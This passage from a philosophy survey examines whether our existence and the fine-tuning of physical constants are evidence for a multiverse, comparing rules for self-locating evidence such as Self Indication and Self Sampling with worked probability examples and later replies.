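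Pust also considers a harder version of the firing squad case, in which the prisoner loses all sensation just after the shots and seems to learn only "I exist now". Pust thinks the prisoner still has other evidence, such as "I exist after the firing squad fires". On some views, "I exist now" also expresses something new at each moment, and could then be evidence. But for someone already certain that he existed a moment before, it would be evidence only that he has continued to exist. This does not help the Cartesian argument, because my continued existence is no more probable if there are other universes.

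Pust concludes that we must give up either Cartesian evidence or the view that evidence is what raises probability, and he prefers to give up Cartesian evidence. However, a later paper, *A Conflict between Indexical Credal Transparency and Relevance Confirmation*, suggests that we may have to give up the probability-raising view. It argues that, for an ideally rational agent, one possible body of total knowledge may never be just another plus the evidence. If so, the problem is not special to "I exist", and R loses much of its force against the Cartesian argument in particular.

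### Treating existence as evidence anyway

Monton and Kotzen both defend using our existence as evidence, Kotzen in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012). They are responding to Elliott Sober rather than Pust. Sober argues that we have to take our existence as given when we ask whether the constants of physics support design. If we exist, he says, the constants must permit life, so the probability that they do is one with or without a designer.

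Monton proposes that we pretend to be less than certain of the old evidence, work out what we would then believe, and see whether adding the evidence back raises the probability of the hypothesis. He admits that it is often unclear what these imaginary probabilities should be, especially if we must suppose we are unsure of our own existence. Pust would go further and say that no rational person could have such probabilities.

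Let E be an observation and I be information about how we came to make it, such as "I am around to observe". Sober's approach compares P(E | H & I) for each hypothesis H. Kotzen instead compares P(E & I | H), which treats I as evidence too. So if a hypothesis makes it more probable that I am around, that counts in its favour.

Kotzen gives several reasons for the change. If K has to include everything about how we made an observation, K will include the fact that we made it, and then no observation could be evidence for anything. R avoids this problem because it keeps in K only what a rational person could not doubt. Kotzen also finds it implausible that your existence could be evidence for other people but not for you. Suppose you know that doctors either stored the fertilised egg you came from carefully or threw it around the laboratory. Everyone else can take your being alive as evidence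 that the doctors were careful, and he thinks you should be able to do the same.

Pruss describes a similar case on his blog, in which your mother ate mushrooms on an island and survived. If she ate them before conceiving you, you would not exist had they killed her. It would be odd if her survival were therefore worthless to you as evidence, when it would have been good evidence had she eaten them after conceiving you.

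We can accept R without accepting that odd result. As with God's box, we can leave "I exist" in K and use a different fact as the evidence, here that she ate the mushrooms. Given that you exist, she is less likely to have eaten them if they are deadly, because women who eat deadly mushrooms rarely go on to have children. Learning that she ate them is therefore evidence that they are safe. Similarly, given that you exist, your egg is less likely to have come from that laboratory if its doctors threw eggs around, so learning that it did is evidence that they were careful.

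These cases therefore do not refute R, but the underlying disagreement remains. Kotzen uses objective probabilities, which measure how likely a hypothesis makes an event, whatever anyone believes, so my existence can easily be more probable on one hypothesis than on another. Pust thinks that evidence must be something a person could have learned, so that it could have changed her mind. Schell sides with Kotzen. Kotzen leaves open whether fine-tuning supports a multiverse, since he thinks the answer may differ from the answer for design.

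### What evidence for a multiverse would need

If R is true, Holder cannot rescue his argument by removing "I exist" from K, because "I exist" belongs in every K. Draper and colleagues also conclude more generally that any evidence for a multiverse must have a probability below one, given that I exist, for someone who does not yet know that evidence.

Standard fine-tuning arguments fail this test. Their defenders usually take it as background that we could exist only in a life-permitting universe. Given that background, my existence in a universe makes it certain that my universe permits life and that some universe does, so neither E nor E* can be evidence.

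This is a second reason to reject those arguments, independent of the this-universe objection. It does not depend on White's assumptions about α, so it also applies to people who answer White by using E* as their evidence. If "my universe permits life" is already certain, it cannot favour any hypothesis over a rival, whether many universes over one or a designer over chance. Pust says that theists and defenders of a multiverse make the same mistake.

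The test does not rule out every argument from physics. Physicists had to discover that life needs narrow ranges of parameters, since "I exist" does not entail it. That discovery could perhaps play the same role as G2 in God's box. It would support M if, given that we exist, narrow ranges were more probable with many universes than with one. On White's assumptions they are not, because the number of universes does not affect α's chance of permitting life, whether that chance is large or small. A designer could change α's chance, so this kind of argument looks more promising for design than for a multiverse.

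Schell suggests another kind of evidence that might pass. Suppose 100 possible settings permit observers, and ours produces 100 times as many as each of the other 99. If there is one universe and it contains observers, the chance that it has our setting is 1/100. In a vast multiverse, about half of all observers (100 out of every 199) live in universes with our setting. If we may reason as though we had been picked at random from all observers, finding ourselves in a universe with our setting favours a multiverse by a factor of about 50, even though we were certain to exist. The argument assumes that our universe has more observers than most life-permitting universes would, which nobody has established. It also requires leaving α's existence out of K.

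## What rules for self-locating evidence imply

Schell's argument about populous universes relies on one rule about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022), Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell apply this rule and two rivals to the fine-tuning argument. Fine-tuning supports a multiverse under all three rules, contrary to White and the 2007 paper.

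### From "this universe" to "my universe"

Isaacs and colleagues agree with White that we must not replace E with the weaker E*. But they reject his reason for thinking E neutral, which is that α has a 1/n chance of permitting life however many universes there are. They reply that a physical chance of 1/n does not settle how confident one should be that α permits life.

In their example, there is either one universe, labeled "Universe One" on the outside, or two, labeled "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Each has an independent 1/n chance of containing life. Roger lives in Universe One but cannot see the label. He says, "Let α be my universe," so α names Universe One, though he does not know this. He knows that Universe One had a 1/n chance of containing life. But for all he knows, α is Universe Two, so he cannot simply conclude that α had the same chance.

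The gap is easier to see with a name whose reference depends on which universe contains life. Let γ name Universe One if Universe One contains life or is the only universe, and Universe Two otherwise. If there are two universes and γ happens to be Universe One, the physical chance that Universe One would contain life was 1/n. But "γ contains life" is true whenever either universe contains life, so its prior probability, given two universes, is nearly 2/n.

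White did not rig α like this, but he did choose it by pointing to the universe he was in. It is unclear what α would name if every universe had been empty. In a 2003 postscript he regretted using the name and asked instead whether other universes would make it more likely that *he* would observe what he does. Isaacs and colleagues follow him and take the evidence to be "I am in a universe that contains fine-tuned life".

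### Three rules and what they cost

Each rule starts with probabilities for what the world contains, without considering which observer you are. It then adjusts the probability of each possible world according to the observers in it. An observer counts as a match if everything you know about your own situation is also true of theirs.

- **Compartmentalized Conditionalization** rules out worlds without a match and leaves the relative probabilities of the others alone. It favours a hypothesis in proportion to the probability that there is at least one match.
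- **Self Indication** multiplies each world's probability by the number of matches in it. It favours a hypothesis in proportion to the expected number of matches.
- **Self Sampling** multiplies each world's probability by the share of its observers who are matches, and rules out worlds without observers.

Suppose three worlds are equally probable. The first contains only one person, in a black room, and the second contains only one person, in a white room. The third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second world. Compartmentalized Conditionalization makes the other two equally probable. Self Indication gives the third world a probability of 2/3, because it has twice as many people in black rooms as the first. Self Sampling gives it only 2/5, because only two thirds of its inhabitants are in black rooms.

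Isaacs and colleagues admit that all three rules face serious objections. Compartmentalized Conditionalization gives no weight to some evidence that seems plainly relevant. Suppose a coin toss decides what three people see. On heads, one sees a red light and two see green. On tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, tails should be twice as probable as heads, but the rule leaves them equally probable because somebody sees red either way. Under this rule, everyday experience can also be overwhelming evidence for a multiverse. Suppose you think there is a one in a million chance that there are 10^100 universes, and otherwise there is one. You then read 410 pages of random letters. Somebody is almost 10^100 times more likely to read exactly those pages if there are that many universes, so the rule makes you almost certain of the multiverse.

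Self Indication favours a trillion universes over one by a factor of a trillion, because they would contain more people like you. Self Sampling avoids this but leads to the "doomsday argument". Suppose a device has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity in 2200, and that otherwise humanity will spread through space for a billion years. Under Self Sampling, you should be nearly certain that the device will go off, because you are a far larger share of everyone who ever lives if humanity ends in 2200. The rule's results also depend on whether we count ants or supercomputers as observers.

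### One universe against four

Isaacs and colleagues compare the rules using a model with either one universe or four. Each universe is a room that contains one person with probability 1/10 and nobody otherwise. Each room is black, white, red or green with equal probability. You find yourself in a black room, and the colour stands for everything else we know about our surroundings.

With one universe, the probability that someone is in a black room is 1/10 × 1/4 = 0.025. With four it is 1 − 0.975^4, or about 0.096, so Compartmentalized Conditionalization favours four universes by a factor of about 3.8. The expected number of people in black rooms is 0.025 with one universe and 0.1 with four, so Self Indication favours four by a factor of 4. Under Self Sampling, the colour of the room makes no difference, because an inhabitant has a one-in-four chance of being in a black room on either hypothesis.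 Only the probability that anyone exists matters. It is 0.1 with one universe and about 0.344 with four, so Self Sampling favours four by a factor of about 3.4.

They also run the model with a person guaranteed in every room, to see what difference fine-tuning makes. In the formulas below, k is the number of universes in the multiverse, p is the probability that a universe contains life, and q is the probability that an inhabitant shares your other evidence. The formulas assume at most one observer per universe.

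| Rule | Factor if life is guaranteed | Factor if life has a 1/10 chance | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | about 2.7 | about 3.8 | (1 − (1 − pq)^k) / pq |
| Self Indication | 4 | 4 | k |
| Self Sampling | 1 | about 3.4 | (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p |

Under each rule, a fine-tuned universe with us in it favours the multiverse. Fine-tuning provides all of that support under Self Sampling and none of it under Self Indication.

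The formula for Self Sampling is also the likelihood ratio of E*. Someone who follows this rule therefore keeps all the support that E* gives to a multiverse, even though she uses her full evidence.

Neither paper applies these formulas to the two-universe example from 2007, but we can. There, k = 2 and p = 1/2, and q = 1 because there is no other evidence. We can again split the total into the support from E* and the effect of what we learn beyond it.

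| Approach | Support from E* | Effect of the further information | Total | Probability of two universes, starting from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and the 2007 paper | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Self Sampling | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/5 |
| Self Indication | 3/2 | 4/3 | 2 | 2/3 |

White's row shows the cancellation effect. Under Self Sampling, learning that I am among the inhabitants adds no support, because I would certainly be one of them if there were any. Under Self Indication it does add support, because two universes could both be inhabited. Compartmentalized Conditionalization gives the same result as Self Sampling here because q is 1.

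Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, shows that his earlier result, which is also 3/2 here, holds even if we were not certain to observe a life-permitting universe if there is one. He lets s be the probability that we observe such a universe if exactly one exists, and assumes that a second such universe would not raise this probability, so s cancels out of the ratio. But he still assumes that we were equally likely to exist in either universe, which White denies.

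### White's postscript

In the 2003 postscript, White imagines an objector whose reasoning resembles Self Indication. The objector argues that more universes contain more living creatures, so there were more opportunities for the objector to be picked from the pool of possible beings. White finds this metaphysical picture dubious. He also raises the promiscuity objection, that the argument is not a fine-tuning argument. He thinks fine-tuning should even weaken it, because the number of conscious beings rises more slowly with the number of universes when life is rare.

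Isaacs and colleagues accept that this is not a fine-tuning argument, but show that White is wrong to say it weakens when life is rarer. Rarer life reduces the expected number of observers by the same proportion on both hypotheses. In their model, the number falls from 1 to 0.1 with one universe and from 4 to 0.4 with four, so the ratio stays at 4.

They also point out that the other two rules, unlike White's objector, connect other universes to my observations without a pool of possible beings. These rules assume only that I am less likely to observe anything if there are no observers at all. That is hard to deny, but White can accept it and still hold that life in another universe would have been someone else's life.

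### Two theorems

Perhaps a better rule, which nobody has thought of yet, would agree with White. Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that limit this possibility. Both rest on four assumptions:

- What each universe is like is independent of the others and of how many there are.
- Universes that are exact duplicates give their inhabitants the same evidence.
- You are certain that there is at least one observer.
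- If the inhabited universes in two possible worlds provide the same evidence, your evidence does not favour either world over the other.

According to the first theorem, the evidence favours k universes over one whenever k is more than 1 and less than 1/p. If one universe in a million permits life, this covers every number from 2 to 999,999.

The proof for two universes compares only the worlds with exactly one inhabited universe. By the fourth assumption, your evidence cannot favour a solitary inhabited universe over one with an empty neighbour. If p is below 1/2, exactly one inhabited universe is more probable with two universes, at 2p(1 − p), than with one, at p. Your existence rules out a single empty universe. The two-universe hypothesis also allows worlds in which both universes are inhabited, so your evidence favours it over the single-universe hypothesis.

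The second theorem has no upper limit on k, but it assumes further that our evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe were inhabited. The evidence then favours any larger number of universes at least as strongly as E* does. Isaacs and colleagues do not think the assumption holds in general. It fails under Self Sampling if our universe has fewer observers than we should expect in an inhabited universe.

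Only the second theorem covers the 2007 example, because 1/p is 2 there and k is not less than 2. The example also shows which assumption White rejects. The probability that exactly one universe permits life is 1/2 if there is one universe. It is also 1/2 if there are two, with a 1/4 chance that only α permits life and a 1/4 chance that only β does. Learning that α permits life rules out the cases where only β does, which halves the odds of two universes against one, given that exactly one permits life. That violates the fourth assumption, because the life in the β cases could be exactly like the life in the α cases. White rules out the β cases because *we* would not be there. The theorems show that he has to treat our absence as relevant, but they do not prove that it is irrelevant.

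### Existence in the prior

The three rules start from prior probabilities that leave open whether anyone exists. Isaacs and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine an agent who knows so little. They treat these "ur-priors" as a measure of evidential support, not as anyone's actual beliefs.

In an appendix they extend the ur-priors to statements about oneself, so that one's own existence counts as evidence like anything else. Suppose someone draws one of three cards to decide whether there will be zero, one or two people, all in black rooms. We then need a probability for "there is exactly one person, and it isn't me". Given that the card is "one", their version of Self Indication gives it probability 1/2, and their version of Self Sampling gives it probability 0.

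The 2007 principle R forbids this, because no rational person could be uncertain of her own existence. But R does not determine how probable a multiverse is for someone who knows that she exists. In the two-universe example, she still has to choose between odds of 1 to 1, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. If she chooses 3 to 2, she can obey R by calling these her starting odds instead of the result of learning that she exists. On this analysis, R does not resolve the disagreement but makes it one about which prior to choose.

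R allows the discovery of fine-tuning to be evidence, but whether it is depends on the rule for self-locating evidence. An extension of the same example, which goes beyond the published papers, shows this. Suppose that a person knows she exists but not whether every universe permits life or each has only a 1/2 chance of doing so, and that her ur-prior treats these possibilities as equally likely and independent of the number of universes. If her starting odds follow Self Sampling, the probability of two universes is 7/13, or about 54%, and it rises to 60% when she learns that the chance is only 1/2. Learning this leaves the probability unchanged at 2/3 under Self Indication and at 1/2 on White's view.

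The same rules give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between, and ask how confident she should be that it landed heads. Applying Self Indication to awakenings gives 1/3. Bradley defends 1/2, and lists a 2008 paper by Draper and Pust among the arguments for 1/3. One can accept 1/3 without treating existence as evidence for a multiverse, because Beauty exists however the coin lands.

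### Replies and later work

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, a reply to Isaacs and colleagues, includes the existence of "this universe" in K, as the 2007 paper does. In its model, a separate coin toss determines whether each of two rooms exists. Each room that exists has a sleeper, who wakes only if a pair of dice comes up double six. The probability that both rooms exist starts at 1/4. For a sleeper who wakes, learning "this room exists" raises it to 1/2, and learning "I am awake in this room" doesn't change it further. This result holds under generalised versions of all three rules.

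The result changes when the sleeper also uses the information "I exist in this context". Self Indication still gives 1/2, but the other two rules give 71/143, or about 0.497. If sleepers wake without needing a double six, those two rules give only 1/3, which is also the probability of two rooms given only that there is at least one. The paper concludes that fine-tuning merely reduces the force of some evidence against a multiverse. But a follower of Self Sampling who knows that at least one room exists should assign two rooms a probability of 1/3 if waking is automatic and almost 1/2 if it takes a double six. Isaacs and colleagues would call that increase support from fine-tuning, and their formula gives the same final figure. Including "this room exists" in K changes which piece of information counts as the support, but not how confident she should finally be.

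In *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, Ruyant (2024) also stresses that the final probability does not depend on how we divide what we know into background and evidence. As a practical test, he proposes counting a fact as evidence if the rival theories make it more or less likely. He therefore rejects the claim that "I exist" must be background, and regards "I am still alive, so the bomb must have been defused" as good reasoning.

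Ruyant thinks the this-universe objection misuses names. Suppose a researcher visits a lung cancer ward, meets Adam, and reasons that Adam was more likely to be there if lung cancer is common. This is a mistake, because everyone she could have met there has lung cancer. "Adam" is only her name for the first patient she met, so she cannot treat him as someone she had picked out in advance. Ruyant thinks "this universe" similarly means the universe we find ourselves in, whichever that is.

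Ruyant does describe a way to rescue White's conclusion, by using Self Indication for the physical possibilities within each theory and Compartmentalized Conditionalization between theories. This fits the view that, if a theory is true, our origins lie at exactly one place among the possibilities it allows. Ruyant thinks that view needs further argument before anyone has to accept it. He doubts the multiverse argument for a different reason, which is that the single-universe hypothesis is not meant to explain the constants, and physicists may yet find a single-universe theory that explains them.

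Saad, in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*, argues that fine-tuning should make us somewhat more confident of a multiverse even if the dispute is unsettled, because White might be right that it is neutral and his critics might be right that it favours a multiverse. To treat one's existence as background knowledge, Saad describes a person who is already awake when she learns that waking required a double six. He gives a 40% chance that the setup is neutral, 40% that it favours two dice rollers over one, and 20% that it counts against two. The discovery then raises the probability of two rollers a few points above 50%, and by more if the alternative to one roller is many.

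Saad's conclusion depends on fine-tuning not counting against the multiverse if the case for neutrality succeeds. Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe. Isaacs and colleagues mention one way this could happen. A God who cared only that at least one universe contained life would ensure that a solitary universe did, but could leave most of a large multiverse barren. Any particular universe would then be more likely to permit life if it were the only one. Someone who takes this possibility seriously should give more weight to the chance that fine-tuning counts against a multiverse, and Saad's small increase could disappear.

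The objection still has defenders. In *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, presented at a physics conference in Miami in December 2025, Boyce (2025) addressed the reply that the objection overlooks an observation selection effect.
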